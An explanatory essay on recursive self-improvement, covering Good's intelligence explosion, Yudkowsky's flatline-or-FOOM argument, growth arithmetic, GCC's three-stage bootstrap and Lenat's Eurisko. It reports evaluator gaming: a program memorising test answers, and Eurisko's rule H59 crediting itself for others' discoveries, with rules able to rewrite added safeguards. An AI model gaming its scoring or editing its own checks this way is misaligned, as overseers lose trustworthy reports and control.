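# Recursive self-improvement: how software that optimises itself could compound, and why it is unlike a virus or a runaway bug

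## What it means for software to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system makes that system, or its successor, better at producing the next improvement. The simplest software example is a program that speeds up other programs. It looks for slow code, writes a faster replacement, runs the tests and keeps the replacement if it passes. Because the program is also made of code, it can do the same to its own source. If it replaces its slow search routine with a faster one, it will find the next piece of slow code sooner.

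The improver is the part of a system that proposes and applies changes, and the evaluator is the test or score that determines whether a change stays. In the example, the improver works on itself, which is unusual. Most AI systems now called self-improving start from a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text and code by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Engineers often leave the weights unchanged, so the model is called fixed, and let the improver change the scaffold instead. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and ordinary code that turn the model into an agent, which can take a series of actions towards a goal. Some authors call the scaffold a harness.

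The self-improvement loop will not necessarily speed up. The program will probably find the easy inefficiencies first, and the harder ones can take longer to find even with a faster search.

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The idea is much older than any program that could attempt it. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, developed it from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention that people need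 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good left the repetition implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay for the research group Forethought. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases in which people still do almost all of the work. Good's argument begins much later in the process, when a machine already beats people at every intellectual activity. Good looked to the human brain for how to build such a machine, and much of his paper sets out a theory of how the brain physically represents meaning and recall, both of which he thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to embody.

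Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, placed the start of the loop earlier, before the machine outdoes people. He used the term "seed AI" in *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998) and gave it a section of its own in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). A seed AI can understand and rewrite its own source code. According to *Seed AI*, a page on the web forum LessWrong, the program might start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds of rewriting. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky also went beyond Good by including growth in the capacity to improve, as well as growth in performance at tasks. For example, a chess program that learns to play better chess has not become better at improving chess programs.

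In his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that a process able to make real progress in developing other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosive rise. He thought steady progress at a human pace was very unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns (each further improvement taking more effort than the last) of exactly the right strength. He considered human history a poor guide because human brains had stayed much the same while knowledge accumulated. An AI that rewrote its own thinking could use its improved thinking to improve itself further, which people had never been able to do.

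Later the same month, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used bonds to explain why a single gain is not enough. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond and now earns $100,500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his total still grows in almost the same straight line. To make it grow exponentially, he must reinvest the coupon payments. Software likewise has to use each gain to find the next one.

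Readers immediately objected to the flatline-or-FOOM claim in the comments at Overcoming Bias, the blog that published the essay. Goetz replied that it was persuasive only if nothing slowed the process at any point, which seemed unlikely. Another argued that research in a single domain gives logarithmic returns, so constant progress needs exponentially rising resources. Hal Finney, a programmer, asked whether a self-improving AI would differ from an optimising compiler, which can speed up its own database accesses without becoming any smarter. Yudkowsky responded by asking for a plausible brake other than diminishing returns. He thought economic growth was slowed largely by bureaucracy and conflicting human incentives, neither of which an AI would have.

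He thought the historical record nearly ruled out diminishing returns strong enough to matter. His case therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly returns diminish. That is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a compiler as for a research laboratory.

### Better answers, better code, better improvers

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least three things. A system can improve a single output, as when a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it, but that gain doesn't carry over to later tasks. A system can also improve its own code or weights, so that the change does carry over. Or it can improve the procedure that finds and makes such changes.

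A chess engine illustrates three kinds of gain. It can spend longer calculating its current move. It can build a table of solved endgames, which makes every later game easier. Or someone, perhaps the engine itself, can write a faster program for generating such tables, which makes the engine quicker to improve from then on. Only the third kind raises the rate of improvement, and it is rare. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which proposes a way to improve self-improving systems, reviews 45 existing self-improving systems and finds that the improver is "almost always a fixed program", which the system does not improve.

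Levels two and three can coincide when a system's ordinary task is the same kind of work as changing itself. If an agent's task is editing software, and its own scaffold is software, getting better at the task might also make it better at rewriting the scaffold. This has to be tested separately, because a change could raise the agent's score on ordinary tasks without making it better at modifying itself.

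The fullest map of the field is a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort them along two axes. One is what the system improves:

| What improves | Typical work | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | revising answers, editing the scaffold, adjusting weights for the task at hand | 393 |
| The trained model | training on data or rewards that the model generates | 340 |
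| The evaluator | better judges, checkers and scoring rules | 318 |
| AI research itself | proposing ideas, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

Another 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is how much of the process runs without people. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal may score the changes while people audit the results and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

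Chen and colleagues place nearly all of the papers in the middle position. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Almost everything they found is bounded. The counts need some care because the corpus is a sample, a single annotator corrected a rule-based classification, about one in seven of the papers from a supplementary search are off topic, and the laboratories' unpublished work is missing.

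The evaluator matters because "better" has no meaning without one. In the survey's material, loops work where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and degrade where it can't. Language models that criticise their own reasoning without outside feedback largely fail to correct it and sometimes make it worse. *MetaRSI / RSI2* shows a similar tendency towards checkable work, with 69% of its 45 systems improving against a closed target such as a test suite or an answer key. Even when a machine can check the target, a system can game the evaluator by raising its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a program that stores the right answers to a finite set of tests will pass them all but fail on an input outside that set.

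One system in the survey, A-Evolve-Training, comes unusually close to a closed loop. It ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights, over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs and chose what to keep. Its result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal score was reaching record highs while the outside score did not change, and the system changed its search to treat a high internal score as a warning. People had still set the objective and the range of options, and the leaderboard result is no evidence that the fourth round was easier than the first.

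In a preprint, the second survey with the same main title, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. They find systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Growing ability against growing difficulty

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, October 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a test for recursive self-improvement based on the work a system needs to produce a better successor. Each generation must meet two conditions. The producer must have contributed to the successor, in the sense that changing some part of the producer would change how the successor came about. The successor must also be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same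 resources. Under this criterion, recursive self-improvement is a chain of such gains in which each system helps to produce the next.

"Comparable" means relative to the system that produced the improvement. The test is whether the next step up from the system's current level takes less work than the last one did. Reaching some fixed score more easily proves little, since any stronger system will do that. Sunehag gives a modest example that qualifies, a program that looks up entries in an unsorted catalogue and sorts as it goes. Each search leaves a partial index that later searches start from, and for a chosen finite sequence of requests, every round takes less work than the one before.

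The arithmetic of such a loop is simple enough to do in full. Suppose each round of improvement makes a program 10% faster on the same computer, and the first round takes 100 days. Measure the work in a round by how long the original version would have needed for it. If that work rises by a fraction *d* from each round to the next, the length of each round is the length of the previous one multiplied by

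*r* = (1 + *d*) / 1.10

Each round is shorter than the last when *r* is below 1 and longer when *r* is above 1. If the rounds get shorter, their total time never exceeds 100 / (1 − *r*) days, however many there are.

With constant work (*d* = 0), the second round takes 91 days, the third 83 and the fourth 75, and the infinite series of rounds totals 1,100 days. If work rises 5% a round, the rounds shorten more slowly and total 2,200 days. If it rises 15% a round, the program still gets faster, but each round takes longer than the last.

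| Rise in work per round | Round 11 takes | Rounds 1 to 10 take | Rounds 11 to 20 take | All rounds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 days | 676 days | 261 days | 1,100 days |
| 5% | 63 days | 818 days | 514 days | 2,200 days |
| 10% | 100 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | no limit |
| 15% | 156 days | 1,231 days | 1,921 days | no limit |

In every row the program is about 2.6 times as fast after ten rounds and 6.7 times as fast after twenty, and the rows differ only in how long those rounds take.

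The totals of 1,100 and 2,200 days are arithmetic limits that no physical system reaches. Getting to day 1,100 would take infinitely many rounds. If the work per round stayed constant, round 101 would have to fit its searching, rewriting and testing into about ten minutes. A little past round 600, a round would have to finish in less time than one operation takes on a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second. Sunehag proves more generally that if work comes in whole steps, a process that starts at *w* steps can be shortened at most *w* − 1 times. Any longer run of gains has to come from larger improvements or from more outside information.

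So the outcome depends on whether ability or difficulty grows faster. On a fixed computer, a round takes longer the more operations the program spends on it, so the 0% and 5% series meet Sunehag's criterion for as long as they last, and the 15% series does not. Economists describe the same comparison using elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another.

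Yudkowsky claims that steady progress is nearly impossible, and in this example he is right that only one value, 10%, keeps every round the same length. But at 9% the full series takes 11,000 days, about thirty years, and for most of that time it would look very much like ordinary steady progress. At 15% progress hardly flatlines, since after about eight and a half years the program is nearly seven times as fast as it was at the start. Real systems would not hold either percentage constant for long.

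Progress can also speed up in calendar time because of resources from outside the loop. If the 15% series also gains 5% more computers every round, capacity grows by 15.5% a round and the rounds begin to shorten, though the program is no better at improving itself than before. Sunehag argues that AI development as a whole can accelerate even while each comparable advance takes more work, provided that enough new people, machines and shared results come in. He cites GitHub, the code-hosting site, which reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. If researchers' time is the bottleneck, the input that limits progress, then handing their work to machines shortens each round even as the total computation rises. An accelerating laboratory is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement until someone has measured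 its inputs.

The test for self-improvement is whether anything in the running program made its own next step easier. People new to the idea tend to picture a virus that spreads from machine to machine or a bug that runs out of control before anyone can stop it. The test can be applied to a well-documented case of each, the Morris worm for the virus and the trading-software failure at Knight Capital for the bug.

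## A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An optimising compiler also looks for instructions that do the same job faster. If a loop calculates the same value a million times, the compiler can move that calculation in front of the loop so that it runs once. If a program calculates a value and never uses it, the compiler can remove the calculation. Programmers wrote each of these optimisations into the compiler as a rule, along with the conditions under which it is safe.

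A compiler is itself a program, often written in a language it can compile. GCC, the GNU project's free compiler, is written largely in C++ and compiles C++, so it can compile and optimise its own source code. This makes it about the nearest thing in daily use to a program that optimises itself. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) compared the speed of standard test programs with and without compiler optimisation. One of them was a version of GCC, which ran 2.8 times as fast when optimised.

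### Three builds and a comparison

A new version of GCC starts out as source code only, so an existing compiler has to produce the first working copy. Developers call this bootstrapping. On an ordinary machine GCC's build does it in three stages, unless the user switches them off:

1. An existing compiler, perhaps an older GCC, compiles the new source code. The result is the stage 1 compiler. It contains all the new optimisation rules, but its own machine code is only as good as the old compiler could make it.
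2. The stage 1 compiler compiles the same source code again and produces the stage 2 compiler. The new rules have now shaped the machine code that implements them.
3. The stage 2 compiler compiles the same source code once more and produces the stage 3 compiler.

According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's internals manual, stages 2 and 3 should in theory be the same. The build compares them before using the stage 3 compiler to build the remaining libraries.

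To see why they should match, separate what a compiler does from how fast it does it. Call the new source code *S*. It describes a translation, *f*, which turns any given source text into one particular piece of machine code. The stage 1 and stage 2 compilers are different files, because different compilers produced them. But both are translations of *S*, so if nothing has gone wrong both carry out *f*, one more slowly than the other. It follows that

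stage 2 = *f*(*S*), the output of the stage 1 compiler when its input is *S*

stage 3 = *f*(*S*), the output of the stage 2 compiler when its input is *S*

A fourth pass would also give *f*(*S*), as would every later pass. In mathematical terms, *f*(*S*) is a fixed point, which is a result that a process returns unchanged.

The third build exists so that this comparison can catch mistakes. Stages 1 and 2 differ for legitimate reasons, so comparing them would reveal nothing. According to GCC's installation guide, a failed comparison normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug. On a few systems the files always look different, so the check is useless there. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, a guide for people who write operating systems, estimates that the full process takes three times as long as a plain build. It also recommends running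 the compiler's test suite afterwards, which is sensible because a faulty rule in *S* could produce the same faulty code in both stages, and the comparison would still succeed.

In GCC's build, any difference between the second and third versions of the compiler counts as a fault, whereas recursive self-improvement would make the third better than the second.

### One gain, then none

Suppose the stage 1 compiler takes 100 minutes to compile its own source code, and a compiler built with the new rules runs 20% faster than one built with the old rules. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

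| Compiler | Time to compile the source code | Gain in speed over the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 100 minutes | – |
| Stage 2 | 83 minutes | 20% |
| Stage 3 | 83 minutes | 0% |
| Stage 4, if anyone built it | 83 minutes | 0% |

The stage 2 compiler is faster because of the 20% gain, but it applies the same rules under the same conditions as stage 1, so it makes the same choices. No amount of effort can produce a further gain while the source code stays the same, which makes this a simpler limit than diminishing returns.

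If a programmer adds a rule to *S*, the build runs all three stages again. The compiler gains once more from the programmer's idea and then settles at a new fixed point.

GCC also offers a build that uses information not in the source code. It first makes a copy of the compiler that counts how often each part of its own code runs. It then compiles with that copy and uses the counts to arrange the final compiler's machine code so that the most used paths run fastest. In experiments with GCC 3.3, this made the compiler about 7% faster at compiling C programs. A second round would measure the same compiler doing the same work, so it should find little new.

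### What Yudkowsky concluded from it

The programmer Hal Finney asked how a self-improving AI would differ from an optimising compiler. Yudkowsky had already answered in *Recursion, Magic*, an essay of 25 November 2008, which rejected the idea of running such a compiler on itself over and over. An optimising compiler can make a program faster but must not change what it does. If it compiles its own source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles that code again, both outputs should be the same. The improvements it makes to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself", so repeating the process would not produce cascading gains.

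He then raised an objection to his own argument. Imagine a compiler with so many possible optimisations to look through that it always runs out of time, and applies whatever it has found by then. A faster copy would get further in the same time, so its output would be different, and better. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and, unrealistically, that the gain in speed is proportional to the amount of searching. The faster copy does 20% more searching, which raises the gain over the original from 20% to 24%. The next copy reaches 24.8%. Each round adds a fifth of what the round before it added, so the total is

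20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25%

and the compiler never gets past that. Yudkowsky writes the fraction that comes back each time as *k*. Here *k* is 0.2, and for an ordinary compiler it is zero.

The ceiling in Yudkowsky's example comes from the 20% he picked. Scott's optimised GCC ran 2.8 times as fast as the unoptimised copy, a gain of 180%. Under the same rule, *k* would be 1.8, and the compiler would become 2.8, then 6, then nearly 12 times as fast as the original, with no limit. Real compilers don't do this, so the weak point must be the assumption that doubling the search doubles the gain in speed. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, but it depends on how quickly a longer search stops finding further gains, which can't be determined from a made-up percentage.

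Yudkowsky returned to the example in December. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the self-optimising compiler to a person who buys a single bond and spends the coupons. In the comments, he explained that such compilers don't explode because a process that feeds on its own output "can bottleneck for a billion years" if that output is flat or bounded.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's longer treatment, explains *k* using the first nuclear reactor, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago ran at a *k* of 1.0006 in December 1942, which was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes. For an AI that invests its abilities in improving itself, Yudkowsky distinguishes a *k* below 1, slightly above 1 and far above 1. He calls the first case an "intelligence fizzle". The best argument he knows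 for it is that ability may grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. Then 1,000 units of work produce 6.908 units of ability. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises ability to 6.915, and another round leaves it at 6.915.

Yudkowsky does not believe this describes minds. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without needing exponentially more effort for each step. But he repeats his prediction that self-improvement will either flatline or accelerate explosively, and he counts every AI that existed in 2013 among the systems that hit a bottleneck without outside help, as a self-compiling compiler does on its second pass.

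Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that, after half a century of failed attempts, the claim that an AI could learn and improve itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". Bootstrapping does work routinely for compilers, because it only requires a faithful translation of source code that people have already finished writing.

### Counting the people

Compilers do get better over the years, and their developers use compilers to write them. One reader of *Recursion, Magic* argued similarly that the loop already exists if one counts the people in it, since computers help build better computers and editors help build better editors. Another replied that the help is slight, because a much better editor needs better concepts, and a moderately good editor is enough for writing them down.

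*Sustained Strong Recursion* offers a test for such claims, which is whether a windfall would speed up progress. Yudkowsky imagined Intel's chip engineers working on ten-year-old computers, and guessed that their next doubling would take perhaps nineteen months instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such machines. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of them could do it without slowing Intel much, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. For compiler developers, the windfall would be a compiler that runs twice as fast. They would spend less time waiting for builds, but would probably not think of new optimisations twice as often.

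In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a computer scientist at Microsoft, suggested that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He meant it partly as a joke on Moore's law, which people often quote as a doubling every 18 months. He reasoned that the ratio of a program's running time without optimisation to its running time with it shows everything that optimisation research has achieved. If the ratio is about 4 and the research has gone on for about 36 years, speed has doubled twice in that time, or once every 18 years. Scott notes that Proebsting chose both numbers to give 18.

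Scott ran the experiment properly, timing a standard suite of test programs on a 600 MHz workstation with the compiler's optimisation switched on and off. Optimisation made programs that work mainly with whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs, which work mainly with decimals, 8.1 times as fast. These figures are probably a little low, because the compiler still did some simple optimising with the option switched off. Scott counted 45 years of research, from 1955, but a single measurement can't show whether the gains came steadily over that time or mostly early.

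A 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, compared the April 2010 and August 2020 versions of LLVM, another widely used compiler, by using both to compile the same 8,500-line library for processing 3D graphics. The 2020 version's code mostly ran 10 to 20% faster, compared with the roughly 50% that Proebsting's estimate predicts over ten years, and in a few tests it ran slightly slower. The programmer who wrote the post proposed that compiler improvements double program speed every 50 years instead, with the interval still growing.

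| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting, 1998 | optimisation on and off, assumed ratio of 4 | 3.9% |
| Scott, whole-number programs | optimisation on and off, measured | 2.8% |
| Scott, scientific programs | optimisation on and off, measured | 4.9% |
| *On Proebsting's Law*, the blog post | compilers of 2010 and 2020, one library | about 1.4% |
| Hardware, as Scott gives it for the period | successive processors | 60% |

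The blog post describes one evening's work, its author says, on code already tuned by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve. A slowdown is plausible but far from proven. The gains don't speed up in any of the figures, though one would expect them to if each better compiler made the next one noticeably easier to write.

The same test gives a rough idea of how much extra searching helps. With optimisation on, the 2020 compiler took about 2.2 times as long as the 2010 one, for a gain of 10 to 20%. Some of the extra time may have gone on things other than searching, but the result is still far from Yudkowsky's assumption that the gain is proportional to the search. If waiting for compilers to run were the slow part of writing them, each generation would slow down work on the next.

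These gains are also limited. An optimising compiler has to preserve what a program does, so the best it can produce is the fastest program that does the same thing. Proebsting suggested that researchers should perhaps work on making programmers more productive instead of making programs faster. That would also help close the self-improvement loop, since programmers write the next compiler.

### What would keep the loop going

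For the loop to continue without people, *S* would have to change from one pass to the next. The program would have to find optimisations it did not already contain, establish that they are safe, and write them into its own source code. Each new *S* would have its own fixed point, so the three-stage build could still check that stages 2 and 3 match. Progress would be a series of fixed points, each faster than the last.

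AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve now search for new optimisations, but discovery alone would not be enough to make a compiler's gains compound. A new rule that speeds up video software speeds up the compiler only if the compiler's own code has the same kind of waste. Even then, a faster compiler brings the next discovery closer only if the search was short of time. If the program instead needed a better idea of where to look, it would have to improve its search rules. *Recursion, Magic* turns here from compilers to Eurisko, a 1980s program whose rules could act on one another.

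## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the first serious attempt at a program that could alter its own methods of discovery. Those methods were heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the everyday example that the expressway gets crowded after 8 a.m. In a program, a heuristic pairs a condition with an action to try when the condition holds.

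The idea for Eurisko came from the failure of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and a few hundred heuristics that Lenat had written and AM could not change. One heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another recommended extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after the first 200 discoveries. AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought the proportion fell because the heuristics suited sets, and AM was by then working on numbers. When he added new heuristics by hand, the proportion rose slightly.

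Douglas Lenat stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so a heuristic that could modify a mathematical idea could also modify a heuristic.

### One turn of the cycle

Each concept in Eurisko was a record with named fields, which Lenat called slots. One slot gave the concept's Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000, and another named its creator. The program kept lists of tasks, ranked by the reasons for doing them. It took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied, and recorded what they produced and how long they took. Heuristics that led to useful results gained Worth, which gave them priority.

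Lenat's *EURISKO*, the main paper on the program, follows a heuristic called H12 through this cycle. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. A third found that H12's quick test for possible relevance joined several requirements with AND, so it made a copy of H12 that joined them with OR. The copy passed the quick test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than H12.

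Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a condition, and another forbade generalising the quick test at all. Most such lessons are too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and tracked the results. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of the other.

Here the program changed how it looked for improvements, which most systems now called self-improving cannot do. The gain was modest, since Eurisko had only learned to avoid one kind of bad edit. Lenat also stored the main loop as a concept so that the program could rewrite it, but every attempt produced bugs.

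### Trillion-credit fleets

Eurisko's best-known result came from Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each entrant in its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament spent a trillion credits on a fleet, following more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, far too many combinations to test one by one. Lenat encoded the game by hand as 146 concepts, and nobody on the project had ever played it.

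Eurisko started from a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. It simulated a battle between two fleets, identified the differences between them and wrote design rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted the earlier battles, it built fleets that obeyed one and broke the others, and tested them against each other. By late 1982 this had taken 1,300 hours of computing.

The fleet that won the national tournament in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 ships with enormous guns. In the usual battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships against 15, and the fourth left it with 46 against one. Most opponents resigned within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships.

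Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the tournament rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on them. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this applied to real naval design, but the goal was to win the tournament.

Lenat read the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and believed that neither could have won alone. He says that Eurisko produced all the unusual designs and recognised the value of most of them. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat survived because nothing could hit it. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit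 Structures* that Eurisko did not recognise the lifeboat's full value, and that they made sure to include one in the tournament fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out that the lifeboat could hold the line while his other ships withdrew for repairs as often as necessary, and his opponent surrendered.

The best evidence that Eurisko's gains built on one another comes from a regional tournament in February 1982. The organisers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days beforehand. Eurisko found a winning design in two days, whereas the first fleet had taken a month of overnight runs. Lenat credited the design heuristics the program had kept, including one that recommended nearly extreme values for almost every parameter. This comes close to meeting Sunehag's criterion, under which a comparable step must take less work than the last one. But nobody ran the program without those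 heuristics, and by then Lenat also knew the game. Even if he was right, Eurisko had become faster at designing Traveller fleets, not necessarily at finding heuristics.

### Chips and its own code

From July 1981, Lenat applied Eurisko to three-dimensional microchips, a field so new that it had no human experts. The program first combined regions of semiconductor and quickly rediscovered well-known devices such as the MOSFET, the standard transistor. Lenat and colleagues found this unsurprising, because those devices were short expressions in the descriptive language they had given it. They then exhaustively searched a simpler model made of cube-shaped tiles, but found few useful designs.

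When heuristics guided the search over the same tiles, one called "Symmetrize" almost immediately led to a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, built a working version in April 1982. The device is better evidence than a simulated victory because it worked outside the computer. But it supports heuristics in general rather than self-improvement, since a good fixed rule would have done just as well.

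The record is more detailed for mathematics. Starting from about 200 concepts, Eurisko considered another thousand in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. These included 7 useful new kinds of slot and 11 valuable new heuristics, or about one heuristic every 45 hours. None of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat does not report how many of the 11 helped to find later ones, so it is unclear whether the process was compounding.

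Eurisko also searched its own code for inefficiencies, as an AI improving its own software would. It was written in Lisp, which has two equality tests. EQUAL compares the contents of two values, while the faster EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried substituting it in its own code. Most of these changes introduced bugs, but a few made the program faster. Lenat had written the code with some care, so there was little waste to remove.

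### The rule that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so well. He monitored it and found that whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring system credited the rules on the list, so H59 was rewarded for work it had not done.

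This is an early case of gaming the evaluator, and it required no intent. Eurisko generated many variants and favoured those with high scores, so a rule that raised its score by editing the records had an advantage over one that had to make a discovery. Eurisko was especially exposed to this because its rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the system could not rewrite it.

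Self-editing could also accidentally damage the evaluator. In the chip work, Eurisko classified one design as a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. It did so only because a bug made the simulator assume a column of components that Eurisko had not specified. Eurisko had introduced the bug while "improving" itself.

### Why most changes to the rules failed

Lenat at first expected heuristics to improve one another as readily as AM's heuristics had produced mathematics, but the results were terrible "time after time". He and John Seely Brown examined the reasons in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which concludes that how a program represents its ideas largely determines whether it can discover new ones.

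AM had been exploring short Lisp programs. It represented "a set of sets" as a couple of lines of code that checked whether something was a set and whether each of its members was too. If AM replaced "set" with "list", the new code tested for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. Small edits often worked like this because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, but it has no such ties to heuristics. Many of Eurisko's early heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and a small random edit to a page of code nearly always breaks it.

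Lenat responded by dividing the heuristics into many more slots, each with a narrow purpose. For example, when he noticed that many heuristics ended by printing a message, he created a slot for final messages. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko learned to propose slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. But people had designed much of this new language of slots, and it needed further changes as Eurisko's concepts grew more complex.

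Heuristics were also hard to test. Lenat estimated that testing one takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. A program working on its own methods therefore gets far fewer trials for the same computing time. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the work per round starts high, so each round has to bring a large gain to justify it.

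Lenat presented Eurisko in 1983 as increasingly successful, and his papers contain no curve that shows it levelling off. The case that it did rests on his explanation of the failures, his later move to other work and the lack of any successor that went much further. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, argued more generally that such programs stall unless they can use their own discoveries as material for the next ones. AM's route from sets to numbers did not meet this condition. One heuristic replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named the results "Numbers". The heuristic could do nothing further with these lists and never ran successfully again, so, like a compiler that compiles itself, it produced a gain only once.

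A human named the lists "Numbers", and critics questioned how much else about AM's performance was unclear. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in *AM* that AI researchers too often built impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work, and used AM as their example. Lenat was already answering similar criticism in October 1982, in notes preserved by SAILDART (1982), an archive of Stanford's early AI files. He conceded that by one count AM had about 150 heuristics, some very large, instead of the 243 he had reported. He also said that the parts his critic found obscure, where AM wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, were central to its success. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

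### The 2008 debate and the recovered code

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko's improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. The changes came from mutation or simple rules, which search slowly, and Lenat had to help with the pruning. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

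Robin Hanson, the economist debating Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, sided with Lenat, who had gone on to build Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense knowledge. Both thought that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated a system's design. On that view, progress would depend on slowly accumulating knowledge, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, a better design might set off the loop suddenly. Eurisko's history doesn't settle this. The slots were knowledge that people had to work out over years, but they were also a change of design, and they made the same editing operations productive again. Newer agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine leave the editing to language models, which were trained on a great deal of human code.

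LessWrong's page on Eurisko calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems, and says its legendary status survived without any released code until Lenat died in 2023. Lenat had said he kept no copy. That November, a programmer known as White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found his old Stanford files, which had been password-protected during his lifetime. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes the discovery and reports that another user soon ran Eurisko with almost no changes. That user, seveno4, has published the code in *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system.

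The program exists and works, and anyone can now study how its rules edit one another. Neither account reports a rerun of the Traveller work, and the finders had not fully sorted those files. Lenat's own papers differ even on basic facts, with one giving the 1981 tournament six rounds and the other counting seven victories. A new run could show how far Eurisko gets by itself, but checking the 60/40 split would also require a record of what Lenat deleted and rewarded each morning.

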